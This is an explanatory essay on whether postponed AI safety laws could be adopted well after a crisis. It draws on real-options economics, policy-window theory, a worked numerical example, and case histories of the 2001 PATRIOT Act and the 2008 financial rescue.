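# Can AI safety measures postponed today still be adopted well after a crisis?

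## Postponed decisions, real options and policy windows

AI safety measures are rules, institutions and technical precautions meant to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. They include compulsory testing before a model's release, duties to report incidents, security standards for developers, and a legal power to halt the training of a dangerous system. Because such measures cost money and can slow useful work, and because people disagree about how large the dangers are, many legislators and commentators favour postponing them. They argue that a later legislature will know more and can adopt the measures then if the danger proves real.

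That argument assumes that a government that declined to act when conditions were calm will manage to act once it is alarmed, in time and with a law that fits the threat. Political exercisability means a government's actual ability to do this. Most of the evidence on it comes from outside AI, from the laws that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, the financial crash of 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and from shocks that led to no law. There have also been cases in AI since 2023. Economists have worked out what the freedom to postpone is worth, and political scientists have studied when governments finally act on a problem. The two groups rarely cite each other, though the case for postponement needs favorable findings from both.

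### What the freedom to wait is worth

One strand of the economics of postponed decisions began with Arrow and Fisher (1974), who brought uncertainty into the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later reduced the model to its simplest form, with two periods and permanent development. Nobody knows how much the land will be worth in the second period, either preserved or developed, until that period starts. Developing at once fixes the land's use for both periods, so an owner who waits can choose the better use after learning these values.

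Write B(0) for the second-period benefit of preserved land, B(1) for that of developed land, and E for the average over everything that might happen. The gain from choosing after the answer arrives, compared with choosing before it, is

E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

This quantity, which economists call option value or quasi-option value, is never negative, because a person who learns before choosing cannot do worse on average than one who chooses on the averages alone. It falls to zero if the owner learns nothing by waiting, or learns the answer but can no longer act on it. Fisher states that the information has value only to someone who has kept the flexibility to use it.

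Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In a passage quoted in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, they wrote that most investment decisions share three features: the firm cannot fully recover its money, the rewards are uncertain, and there is some leeway about timing. Such a firm holds a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly and hard-to-reverse step later, after learning more. Taking that step is called exercising the option.

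Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected output is worth $1,100, so building today yields an expected net gain of $300. But a firm that waits a year can pay $800 for a factory worth $1,650 if the price rises, and spend nothing if it falls. The expected gain from waiting, discounted to today, is $386. The freedom to decide next year is therefore worth $86, and the firm should wait.

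If the factory costs less than $642, however, the firm should build at once, because the revenue lost by waiting a year then outweighs the benefit of avoiding a mistake. The firm also has little reason to wait when a rival is about to enter the market or a patent is about to expire. Pindyck's $386 figure holds only "assuming that the actual decision to invest can indeed be made next year". That assumption is safe for a firm with money in the bank, but it is disputed whether a legislature could still act later.

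*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility that, unlike in the widget factory example, have opposite effects on when to act. A rule imposes sunk costs, such as scrubbers that a power station must install and cannot resell, and these favour waiting. The damage that the rule would prevent may also be permanent, which favours acting early, even where an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject the policy. In the first version of Pindyck's model, greater uncertainty about future damage raises the level of damage at which a government should commit itself. When both kinds of irreversibility matter, the effect can go either way, as Charles Kolstad had found in earlier work that Pindyck reviews. The theory therefore gives no general reason to delay, and the choice depends on whether acting too early or waiting too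 long would be harder to undo.

### The option that regulators hold over AI

In February 2025, Will Rinehart applied this theory to AI bills in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank (Rinehart, 2025). He starts from the pacing problem, the widening gap between fast-moving technology and slow-moving law. He argues that lawmakers should often wait to see where problems arise, because rewriting the rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong. Most people draw the opposite conclusion from the pacing problem, that lawmakers should hurry. Rinehart says regulators hold a "regulatory real option" because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve. He therefore thinks the benefits of a new rule should outweigh both its direct costs and the flexibility lost by adopting it.

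He adds that AI remains subject to existing law during any delay. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to it, and also cites case law on algorithmic discrimination, consumer protection powers and the authority to recall products. He concedes that companies face uncertainty when a regulator keeps its options open, which is one reason large firms ask for federal statutes. To critics who think the risks are too great for delay, he replies that robust tools already exist, that speculative risks call for federal action rather than hurried state laws, and that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

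Much of this is persuasive on its own terms. Rules are hard to undo, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity stresses in its case for using option analysis widely. It cites a Deloitte estimate that 67.4% of US regulations have never been updated. That figure measures inertia only loosely, because a rule that nobody amends may be working. The Center also grants that option value does not always favour waiting. But a bad rule made in a hurry would also be hard to undo, so anyone who argues for waiting now should also count the lasting harm a botched law could do later.

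Rinehart borrows from the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan the observation that an investor faces "a choice between adopting now or deferring the decision until later". This framing omits the possibility that a deferred measure is never adopted, or that a worse one is adopted instead. His list of existing powers addresses the doubt about whether officials would have any law to act under, though a power to recall consumer products may be of little use against a system that its developer has not yet sold. His point about detection is also incomplete, because detecting a danger helps only if somebody then acts on it.

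Molk and Rowell (2016) argue in *Reregulation and the Regulatory Timeline* that earlier regulatory decisions change the industry, and with it the costs and workable choices that later regulators face. They therefore object to the habit of treating regulation as a switch that an agency can turn on, off and on again. They agree with Rinehart that later regulators know more, and add that a government can make this knowledge cheaper to obtain by building data-gathering into the policies it adopts today.

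### Why a series of choices may not be an option

Adner and Levinthal's *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) raises a sharper objection from business strategy. It examines managers who call any staged project an option because they could always stop later. A stock option differs from most such projects because its holder cannot influence the stock's value, the market shows the stock's price every day, and the contract has an expiry date. The holder therefore knows in advance what would make exercising the option worthwhile and when the decision is due.

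Inside a company, by contrast, there is no natural moment to stop a project. A failed trial shows that a technology did not work with this budget and in this market, but no result proves that it can never succeed, so its champions can always propose another market or another year. The project managers' careers are tied to it, while the executives above them oversee a whole portfolio and care less about any one project. Without a deadline, the two sides bargain over when to quit, and the outcome can depend on who has more influence. One firm kept a "death row" of projects that it had formally marked for termination but that kept surviving. If the firm had valued those projects on the assumption that it would stop them after bad news, the valuations were wrong from the start. Adner and Levinthal argue that a sequence of decisions becomes an option only when the organisation fixes in advance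 the criteria for the later decision, its date and the people who will make it.

The argument is about firms that cannot stop pursuing a technology because no failed trial proves it hopeless. It applies fairly well to a government that has postponed a safety law, though the risk there is that the government never starts. No single incident proves that the time has come, danger has no market price, and the companies that a law would bind hold much of the evidence about AI systems. The postponed bill also has no expiry date, so the government is never forced to decide on it.

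Adner and Levinthal acknowledge a drawback to this remedy, which is that strict criteria make a firm throw away useful discoveries it did not foresee. Similarly, a legislature that names its grounds for action years ahead may name the wrong danger. Still, a trigger is a direct way to give a postponed law the structure they ask for. A trigger is a provision that puts a measure into effect when a stated condition occurs, without a new vote.

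### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the later decision. Suppose that a safety measure costs 20, and that a threat has a 0.3 probability of being real and would do 100 in harm if unchecked. The measure removes 80% of the harm if adopted now, but only 60% if adopted after a warning, because it starts late. Suppose also that the warning comes whenever the threat is real and never otherwise, an assumption that favors waiting.

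| Course of action | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0.3 × 100 | 30 |
| Act now | 20 + 0.3 × 20 | 26 |
| Wait, and always adopt after a warning | 0.3 × (20 + 40) | 18 |
| Wait, and adopt 70% of the time | 0.3 × (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100) | 21.6 |
| The same, with half of the adoptions crude | 0.3 × (0.35 × 60 + 0.35 × 130 + 0.3 × 100) | 28.95 |
| Wait, but spend 2 on preparation first | 2 + 0.3 × (0.81 × 60 + 0.09 × 130 + 0.1 × 100) | about 23.1 |

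Acting now costs 20 in every case and leaves 20 of harm when the threat is real. Waiting costs nothing in the seven cases out of ten where there is no threat. If later adoption is certain, the expected total of cost and harm is therefore 18 for waiting and 26 for acting now. As in the widget factory example, waiting is better unless the measure is cheap. If it cost less than about 8.6, acting now would be better even with adoption guaranteed.

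If the legislature fails to act after three warnings in ten, the loss from waiting rises to 21.6, which is still lower than the loss from acting now. Waiting remains the better choice until the chance of adoption drops to one third, so political paralysis has to be severe to defeat the case for delay by itself.

Bad lawmaking does more damage to the case for waiting. A tailored measure targets one threat and fits how that threat works. A crude measure is a hurried rule that is too broad, aims at the wrong target or costs more than it needs to. Suppose a crude measure costs 60 and removes 30% of the harm, and half of all adoptions are crude. The loss from waiting then rises to 28.95. That makes waiting worse than acting now and barely better than never acting, so the option to wait has almost no value left. With adoption at 70%, waiting becomes the worse choice once about three in ten adoptions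 are crude.

This result depends on the harsh assumption that the crude measure costs 60 and prevents harm of 30, so passing it is worse than doing nothing. Waiting does better when hurried laws are merely mediocre. But if more than 57% of adoptions are as bad as this, a greater readiness to legislate after a warning makes the expected outcome worse.

The last row of the table adds preparation. The government spends 2 whether or not the threat is real, and in return adoption rises to 90% and the crude share falls to a tenth. The loss is about 23.1, which is lower than from acting now and much lower than from waiting unprepared. Nearly all of the gain comes from having fewer crude laws. Raising adoption to 90% while half of the laws stayed crude would lower the loss by only 0.3, whereas cutting the crude share alone would lower it by almost 6. Some participants in the dispute over waiting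 recommend this middle course of building capacity while leaving the measure itself for later.

If a postponed measure were certain to be adopted well later, waiting would be the better choice whenever the probability of the threat is below one half. If the chance of adoption is 70%, and half of adoptions are crude, waiting is better only when that probability is below about 26%. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about delay because one has more trust in the legislature to adopt the measure well.

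### How a policy window opens

In the option models, the decision maker chooses when to act. Political scientists who study legislation describe a situation more like an option that its holder can exercise on only a few days, without knowing in advance which ones.

The standard account is John Kingdon's, from his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of the US federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that it replaced a step-by-step model in which politicians spot a problem, officials draw up solutions and politicians pick the best. Kingdon saw three mostly independent processes running side by side, which he called streams. In the problem stream, conditions compete for attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, party majorities, interest groups and the national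 mood. Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet, in a short period that Kingdon called a policy window.

Policy proposals take years to develop, though attention can shift in a day. Researchers, congressional staff and interest groups circulate an idea, criticise it and trim it until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who must vote for it. Attention usually moves on before anyone could do this from scratch, so the work has to be done beforehand. In Kingdon's words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". A proposal written before a crisis may also help to produce the will to act. Cairney and Zahariadis, drawing on Kingdon, argue that attention to a problem may last only when policymakers know that a solution exists.

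The same process helps to explain why some measures are crude. Advocates often take a proposal they designed for another purpose and attach it to whatever problem comes along. When a major bill looks likely to pass, other groups rush to add their own proposals, which American legislative practice makes easy. A policy window therefore favours proposals that are ready, and these may fit the new danger badly.

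In *Travelling Far and Wide*, Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022) argue that a policy window can open in the problem stream, through a crisis or a sharply worsening statistic, or in the politics stream, through a new government or a swing in public mood. A good new proposal never opens one by itself. In their account, getting a measure onto the agenda opens a second window, for deciding whether it becomes law, in which a political leader has to build a majority through package deals and concessions. These compromises can substantially change a carefully tailored measure, even when everyone agrees that something must pass.

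According to The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, which summarises Kingdon, a window can close because the crisis passes, the problem appears solved, a key person leaves, people decide that the effort is going nowhere, or no single proposal emerges from the competing ones. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows close before anyone uses them.

Kingdon's framework is good at listing the conditions a successful law required, but it gives much weaker guidance on the odds that the next crisis will produce those conditions. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that apply the framework, and they report a long-standing criticism that researchers use his terms but define them differently. An analyst who already knows whether a law passed can nearly always find three streams that met or failed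 to meet.

### Focusing events and fading attention

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that their effects differed. The wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in 1989 did highly visible damage, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its invisible effects and an already polarised debate.

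The contrast matters for AI because people who favour waiting often count on a warning shot, meaning an incident or revelation alarming enough to change minds but not so harmful that the response comes too late. An AI failure may leave nothing as visible as oil on a beach. It may also happen after people have taken sides, and each side can then read it as proof of what it already believed. Kingdon thought that when the agenda is crowded, even a major event may fail to hold attention unless it reinforces an existing worry.

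Attention after a crisis also doesn't guarantee well-aimed policy. Birkland (2018) calls for careful scrutiny of the appealing idea that events reduce ambiguity and so speed up policies that address the real problem. Tankers are again an example, since national and international legislation later required them to have double hulls. Dikos (2007) argues that these rules may well improve safety, but that they committed the industry to large sunk costs under significant uncertainty and gave up the option to wait. Whether or not the rules were a mistake, a disaster can end a long delay before lawmakers have the knowledge that waiting was supposed to provide.

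The other difficulty is that attention fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle with five stages, which *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists. In the first, a problem exists but few people care. Then come alarmed discovery and enthusiasm for solving it, a growing sense of what a solution would cost, a gradual loss of interest, and a long aftermath in which interest occasionally returns. Simonpoli (2023), summarising Downs, attributes the loss of interest to some people losing heart, others seeing that reform would threaten their own position, and the rest growing bored, often because a newer issue has reached the stage of alarm.

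The third stage is a problem for any measure that legislators postponed because of its cost. The alarm gives them a reason to pass it, but then the objection to its cost returns. Public interest can fade quickly, though the speed varies by issue. According to *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, support for new gun laws in the United States can jump by as much as 20% just after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month.

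Some evidence is more favourable to postponement. The 1985 article tested Downs's cycle and found that organisational activity in government peaks during the height of public concern or just after it. Governments do respond to alarm, and the response can outlast the peak a little. But an agency can reorganise itself, or a committee can hold hearings, without anyone adopting the postponed measure.

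### Four conditions for acting later

A government can adopt a postponed measure well only if it has legal authority, political will, a sound design and enough time all at once. A crisis affects these unequally.

Legal authority means that some body has the power to impose the measure, under existing law or a new statute that it can pass. Rinehart's list of federal powers is relevant to this condition. In any given crisis, the useful test is whether officials have power over the particular conduct that caused the danger, since even a long list of powers may not cover it.

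Political will means that enough of the people who must agree do agree, for as long as the procedure takes. A focusing event can create it overnight, but can also create support for the wrong measure or a dispute in which each side wants a different law. Poll numbers and speeches are therefore weak evidence of political will, and votes, signatures and enforcement are stronger evidence.

A measure is soundly designed if it fits the threat at a tolerable cost and later legislators can correct it. This depends partly on which proposals already existed when the crisis came, who had written them and for what purpose. In the worked example, sound design affected the result more than the chance of adoption did.

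Enough time means that the measure takes effect while it can still prevent most of the harm. That includes time for drafting, voting, hiring staff and bringing companies into compliance, so a law can pass within days and still come too late if its duties begin two years later. The example accounted for delay by assuming that a late measure removes 60% of the harm instead of 80%. For a threat that does its damage within weeks of the first warning, a late measure could remove close to none of the harm.

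## The USA PATRIOT Act after September 11

The USA PATRIOT Act is the best-known American case of a legislature responding to a disaster by granting powers that officials had sought for years. President George W. Bush signed it on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the attacks. It made it easier for police and intelligence agencies to wiretap, search and collect records, and it changed the law on immigration and money laundering. Congress clearly had the will to act, but people still argue over whether haste made the law worse, and whether the expiry dates on parts of it let later members correct the mistakes.

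### From draft to signature

The Senate acted first, attaching a Combating Terrorism Act to a spending bill on September 13 after about half an hour of debate. Wong (2005) reports in *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* that senators received the text only 30 minutes before that debate, although nearly half of its provisions had passed the Senate a year and a half earlier. Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, objected that no committee had examined the measure.

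Attorney General John Ashcroft had meanwhile asked Viet Dinh, one of his assistant attorneys general, to draft a larger bill. Dinh asked investigators and prosecutors around the country what they needed and gathered about fifty proposals, most of them familiar from earlier debates. One of his helpers had worked on the measures that followed the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The administration sent its draft to Congress on September 19, and Ashcroft wanted a vote within the week.

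At a House Judiciary Committee hearing on September 24, every Democrat and a few Republicans opposed the timetable, and the Republican chairman, James Sensenbrenner, postponed work on the text. He then wrote a compromise bill with the committee's senior Democrat, John Conyers. On October 3 the House Judiciary Committee (2001) announced that it had approved this bill by 36 votes to 0 after more than six hours of debate.

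The full House never voted on that text. The Senate passed its own bill by 96 to 1 on the night of October 11, and the next morning the House Rules Committee replaced the committee's version with a new bill, H.R. 3108, and allowed one hour of debate and no amendments. The speeches in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 2975, PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001) show how little the members knew about the new text. David Obey, who warned that members would "vote blind", put its length at 140 pages, while William Delahunt put it at 187 and said nobody had had time even to peruse it.

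The substitute changed less than these complaints suggest, though many of its changes affected safeguards. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Description of the latest version of the PATRIOT Act* (2001), the majority's staff wrote that most core provisions were very similar or identical to the committee's. But they regretted losing many carefully written provisions, which were lost because the negotiators had started from the Senate's text and dropped most House provisions not in it. The committee's version had required a court's approval before prosecutors shared grand jury evidence with intelligence agencies, while the substitute required only that they notify the court afterwards. The substitute also dropped a rule on excluding evidence and extended the new powers' expiration date from two years to five.

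The House passed this version the same day, and the two chambers then skipped the usual conference committee. Beryl Howell, a lawyer on Leahy's staff, later wrote *Seven Weeks*, the main insider's history of the Act. According to Wong's summary of it, the administration feared that the conference's leaders might endanger the bill. The final votes were 357 to 66 in the House on October 24 and 98 to 1 in the Senate the next day, according to Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005).

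### Old proposals, new limits

Much of the Act consisted of proposals written before the attacks. Wong traces several items in the Justice Department's draft to the 1996 anti-terrorism package, including roving wiretaps, access to telephone and internet companies' customer records, and powers to seize personal property. In History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), a New York law professor recalls that many observers saw the bill as a collection of extreme ideas that earlier lawmakers had repeatedly rejected as inconsistent with American traditions. This fits Kingdon's picture of advocates lying in wait with their solutions.

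But a proposal isn't bad just because legislators once refused it. They may have undervalued it while the danger seemed remote, and the case for waiting depends on their correcting such mistakes once they know more. Some of the old proposals closed real gaps. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that governs wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists, investigators needed a separate order for each telephone, so a suspect could escape surveillance by changing phones. The PATRIOT Act let them use roving wiretaps, which follow the person instead and were already available to criminal investigators. Even Louise Slaughter, who led the floor opposition to the substitute, counted this change among the bill's worthy provisions. Another change let a judge overseeing a terrorism investigation issue search warrants for other districts, so investigators didn't have to find a local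 judge for each search.

Congress also refused or softened much of what the administration wanted. Vermeule (2008) recounts in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* that the first draft would have let the attorney general detain any foreigner indefinitely on national security grounds, without judicial review. The Act limited this detention to seven days and added judicial review. House Republicans inserted a right to sue officials who released wiretap information, and an inspector general's post for civil liberties in the Justice Department. The law had required foreign intelligence to be the primary purpose of a surveillance request. The administration wanted it to be only "a purpose", and Congress settled on "a significant purpose".

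Vermeule, who rejects the general claim that emergencies lead legislatures to hand over too much power, points out that the president was in a hurry too. When White House negotiators objected to the bill's expiry dates, the Senate's Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, asked whether Bush would veto it over them. The negotiators' lawyer, Timothy Flanigan, conceded that Bush would not, and the dates stayed in the bill.

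Observers disagree about how much the bargaining achieved. The Association of College & Research Libraries' *Washington Hotline* called the result "only modestly changed" from Ashcroft's draft, while Vermeule says the administration got far less than it proposed. They disagree partly because they count different things. Congress removed the most extreme request, indefinite detention, but most of the surveillance powers survived in some form. Howell, whom Vermeule quotes, concludes that the administration did not get everything it asked for and "also got a lot it did not ask for".

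### Section 215 and the telephone records

Section 215 let the government obtain business records by applying to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. When Congress renewed the section in March 2006, it added a requirement that the records be "relevant to" an investigation. Despite this apparent limit, the court issued its first order for the bulk collection of telephone records 76 days after the renewal, on May 24, 2006, according to the national security blog emptywheel. The National Security Agency (NSA) then collected records of who had called whom, when and for how long, for huge numbers of Americans under no suspicion. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because it would include some terrorists' calls.

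The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch (Medine 2014, *Statement of David Medine*), published its assessment in January 2014. It found no case in which the programme had directly contributed to uncovering a previously unknown terrorist plot (excerpt on Free Government Information). The board also concluded that section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the collection and recommended ending it. Two members dissented.

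The board had access to classified briefings, so its finding on usefulness carries more weight than campaigners' claims on either side. The finding doesn't show that section 215 was useless in ordinary cases, where investigators asked for a particular person's records. It also didn't end the programme by itself. A year later the board graded its first recommendation "not implemented", as Common Dreams (2015) reported.

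### Section 213 and the drug cases

Section 213 allowed delayed-notice searches, which critics call "sneak and peek". Officers enter and examine a property while the occupant is away, and tell them only later. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* says the legality of such searches had been uncertain before 2001, so defenders could present the section as a clarification of the law. Civil rights groups replied that the FBI could already delay notice when it needed to.

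Police used delayed-notice searches sparingly at first, carrying out 47 between September 2001 and April 2003. In 2005 Howard Coble, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, told The Washington Times (2005) that only 61 of 32,000 federal warrants had been delayed-notice warrants and that nobody had abused the section. By fiscal year 2010 requests had reached 3,970, of which 0.9% concerned terrorism, according to VICE News. In 2013 there were 11,129 requests, including 9,401 for narcotics and 51, about 0.5%, for terrorism, according to an analysis by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in Common Dreams (2014). In 2020 courts issued close to 20,000 delayed-notice warrants. The Congressional Research Service puts the share of drug cases above 70% and counts fewer than 250 terrorism investigations that used the power. The rate of growth is uncertain because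 the 2013 figure counts requests and the 2020 figure counts warrants issued, but terrorism accounted for a tiny share in 2010, 2013 and 2020.

The police who used section 213 in drug cases were complying with it, because its text never limited it to terrorism. Slaughter had warned the House in 2001 that the bill's powers would apply to any criminal case. Congress passed a general police power, which might have had merits of its own, as an emergency measure against terrorists, and members never had to decide whether they wanted it for drug investigations.

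Congress began requiring these statistics only when it renewed the act in 2006. The renewal law required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to report on delayed-notice warrants every year, and the office's *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions* dates the requirement from fiscal year 2007. Before then, Congress had no regular count of how often police used the power.

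### What the expiry dates achieved

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Department of Justice lists sixteen sections of the Act, including Section 215, that were due to expire at the end of 2005. During the renewal debate, a senator said in the Congressional Record (2005) that members had added these dates because they did not know which tools investigators would need. In effect, Congress had adopted the powers early and tried to keep the option to revise them. The Congressional Research Service (2005) noted that Section 213 had no expiry date.

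The deadline forced a debate. In December 2005 the Senate agreed only to a temporary extension, which sent negotiators back to work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Life for Patriot Act Is No Bush Win*. The settlement of March 2006 made fourteen of the sixteen sections permanent, with modest changes, and set new expiry dates for the other two, section 215 and the roving wiretaps. Members may have learned little from the debate, however. *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society* describes it as held in "virtually complete darkness", because the administration insisted on keeping its powers but gave almost none of the details needed to judge them.

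Congress then extended the remaining temporary powers several more times. In early 2011 it postponed their expiry by ninety days to allow further debate. Waxman expected another renewal, according to *Extending Patriot Act Powers*, by Waxman and Masters, and Congress renewed the powers that year until 2015. Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* counts seven renewals of section 215 before Congress reformed it.

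Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, concludes from such results that sunsets entrench the errors they are meant to correct. She argues that their supporters make wrong assumptions about how the world will have changed by the expiry date and overlook how much the president dominates counterterrorism policy. The promise of a later review also makes worried legislators more willing to vote for an excessive law now. In the October 12 debate, for example, Mark Kirk, a supporter of the substitute, reassured the House that nothing in it would last more than five years, but the final Act made section 213 and several other sections permanent from the start.

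The strongest evidence against Berman's article came shortly after it was published. Section 215 was due to expire again at the end of May 2015, and this time Congress could not agree on a simple extension, so the authority lapsed briefly. On June 2 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies, where the government could request them using specific search terms. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* credits the deadline for the reform, since Snowden's leaks were already two years old and the debate might otherwise have continued with the programme intact. *Sunsets Need Sunshine* agrees that the deadline was necessary, but adds that the reform would not have passed without Snowden either. In March 2020 the section lapsed again when Congress failed to complete a renewal (Congressional Dish, 2021), and an older, narrower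 power over business records took its place.

Section 213 gives a rough idea of what happens without an expiry date. In July 2003 the House voted overwhelmingly to repeal part of the Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Planned Sequel to Patriot Act Losing Audience*. The vote targeted the delayed-notice power, but the measure never became law and the searches multiplied. Opponents of section 213 needed a majority in both chambers to change it, whereas in 2015 supporters of section 215 needed one just to keep it. Two sections are too few to settle the matter, and the telephone programme was also far more notorious than the delayed-notice searches. Still, the comparison suggests that an expiry date helps mainly when someone outside the government can see how officials are using the law.

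### The Act against the four conditions

Three of the four conditions for acting well after a crisis were largely present in 2001. Congress had the legal authority to grant new powers, though the executive later stretched one of them beyond what the oversight board thought the statute allowed. The will to act was overwhelming but short-lived, as the House vote of July 2003 shows, though the permanent sections did not depend on it lasting. There was also enough time, because Dinh could assemble a draft within days from existing proposals. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an online essay on AI policy by gabsherm, draws the lesson that people worried about AI should write and circulate their own proposals before a crisis comes.

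The Act's provisions were unevenly designed. Roving wiretaps targeted a known way of evading surveillance. Section 213 was a crude response to terrorism, since it was used almost entirely in other cases, and section 215 was loose enough to support a programme that most members of Congress had never knowingly approved. Three weeks of committee work had produced a more careful bill than the administration's, with unanimous support from both parties, so the crisis did not by itself prevent careful drafting. House leaders then gave up several of that bill's safeguards in a single morning to keep a deal with the Senate and the White House.

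Having proposals ready also did not ensure that Congress took up the most relevant ones first. Jeff Flake complained that the bill did nothing serious about visas, though at least three of the nineteen hijackers had overstayed theirs. He tried to add a remedy, but the ban on amendments blocked him. James Oberstar wanted the House to deal with airport security instead. After the bombing of Pan Am flight 103, he had sat on a presidential commission that recommended, about eleven years earlier, that the country treat aviation security as a national responsibility. The Senate had passed an aviation security bill by 100 to 0 the night before, but the House took up the surveillance bill first, and the aviation bill did not become law until November.

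## The 2008 financial rescue and the dispute over legislating in a crisis

In the spring of 2008, US Treasury officials wrote a plan for what to do if the banking system began to fail. They expected Congress to refuse them the powers they needed until that happened. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, they asked for $700 billion, and Congress passed a law about two weeks later. Like the Justice Department in 2001, they had ideas ready, but both the law and their use of it differed from their first request.

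### The April memo

Bear Stearns, another investment bank, collapsed over the weekend of March 14, 2008, and the Federal Reserve financed its sale to J. P. Morgan. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson's staff then began planning for something worse. Phillip Swagel, the assistant secretary for economic policy, and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo that went through more than a dozen versions in March and April. They titled it "Break the Glass", after the fire alarms people use only in an emergency, and presented it to Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke in April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*. Swagel's *The Financial Crisis* (2009) is the fullest account of what followed, though he admits that readers will find it defensive.

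According to the memo, the banks lacked capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, more than they lacked cash. The Federal Reserve can lend cash, but a loan does not replace lost capital. The memo listed four remedies. The government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans so that fewer borrowers would default. An outside estimate put American financial institutions' mortgage losses at $250 billion, and the memo described a fund of $500 billion.

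All four remedies needed new legislation, and Swagel saw no prospect of it. The economy was still growing, tax rebates were only starting to reach households, and the Democratic leaders of Congress distrusted the White House. He found it even harder to imagine Congress creating such a fund and leaving it unused. Paulson and Bernanke could ask Congress to act only once they could say that the system was about to collapse, and "by then it could well be too late". Three of Paulson's former aides, Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), add in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that officials feared a refusal might itself set off the collapse. The option models leave out this kind of risk, since in them finding out whether an option is still available does no harm.

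Officials never tested their belief that Congress would refuse, and events that summer suggest they were somewhat too pessimistic. In 2006 Paulson had failed to get Congress to strengthen the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that bought and guaranteed home loans. On July 13, 2008, with both companies' share prices falling, he asked again for those regulatory powers, along with authority to put almost unlimited public money into the companies. Congress agreed within three weeks. Paulson hoped that having this authority would calm investors and he wouldn't need to use it, but by September 7 the government had taken control of both companies.

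Congress granted a large standby power before Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed, though only after markets had turned against them. A fund for the whole banking system would have been harder to get approved, because investors already assumed that the government stood behind these two companies.

### Three pages in September

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15, and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG the next day. A large money market fund then reported losses, investors pulled their savings out of similar funds, and major companies told the Treasury they might soon run out of cash. On September 18 Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for authority to buy mortgage assets. Two days later the Treasury sent them a three-page bill that requested $700 billion, let the secretary set the terms of each purchase, and barred courts and agencies from reviewing his decisions.

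This three-page bill was a new text. It asked for more money than the April memo, an internal list of four options, and openly pursued only one of them. Some accounts conflate the two; gabsherm, for example, writes that the Treasury drafted the three-page proposal months before the crisis. The Treasury had prepared its diagnosis and its list of remedies in advance, but it had no draft statute that Congress had seen and no working method for buying the assets. Swagel says that officials meant the bill as a starting point for negotiation, and he concedes that sending such a bare text was a mistake.

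Paulson chose asset purchases partly because he disliked government ownership of banks and thought that talk of it would frighten investors. Another reason was political. Swagel believes that no House Republican would have voted to buy stakes in banks, and that Democrats would not have passed such an unpopular bill without Republican support. Many academic economists preferred buying stakes at the time, because buying an asset from a bank strengthens the bank only if the government pays more than the asset would otherwise fetch.

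Negotiators from both parties agreed on a longer bill on September 27, but the House rejected it two days later by 228 to 205. The S&P 500 share index fell 8.8% that day, a loss of more than $1 trillion. The Senate then passed an amended version, and the House accepted it on October 3 by 263 to 171. ProPublica's *House Vote 681* shows that 172 Democrats and 91 Republicans voted for it. Posner and Vermeule point out in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* that the new version also contained many largely unrelated tax breaks, added to win support. This makes it hard to tell how many members changed their votes because the market fell.

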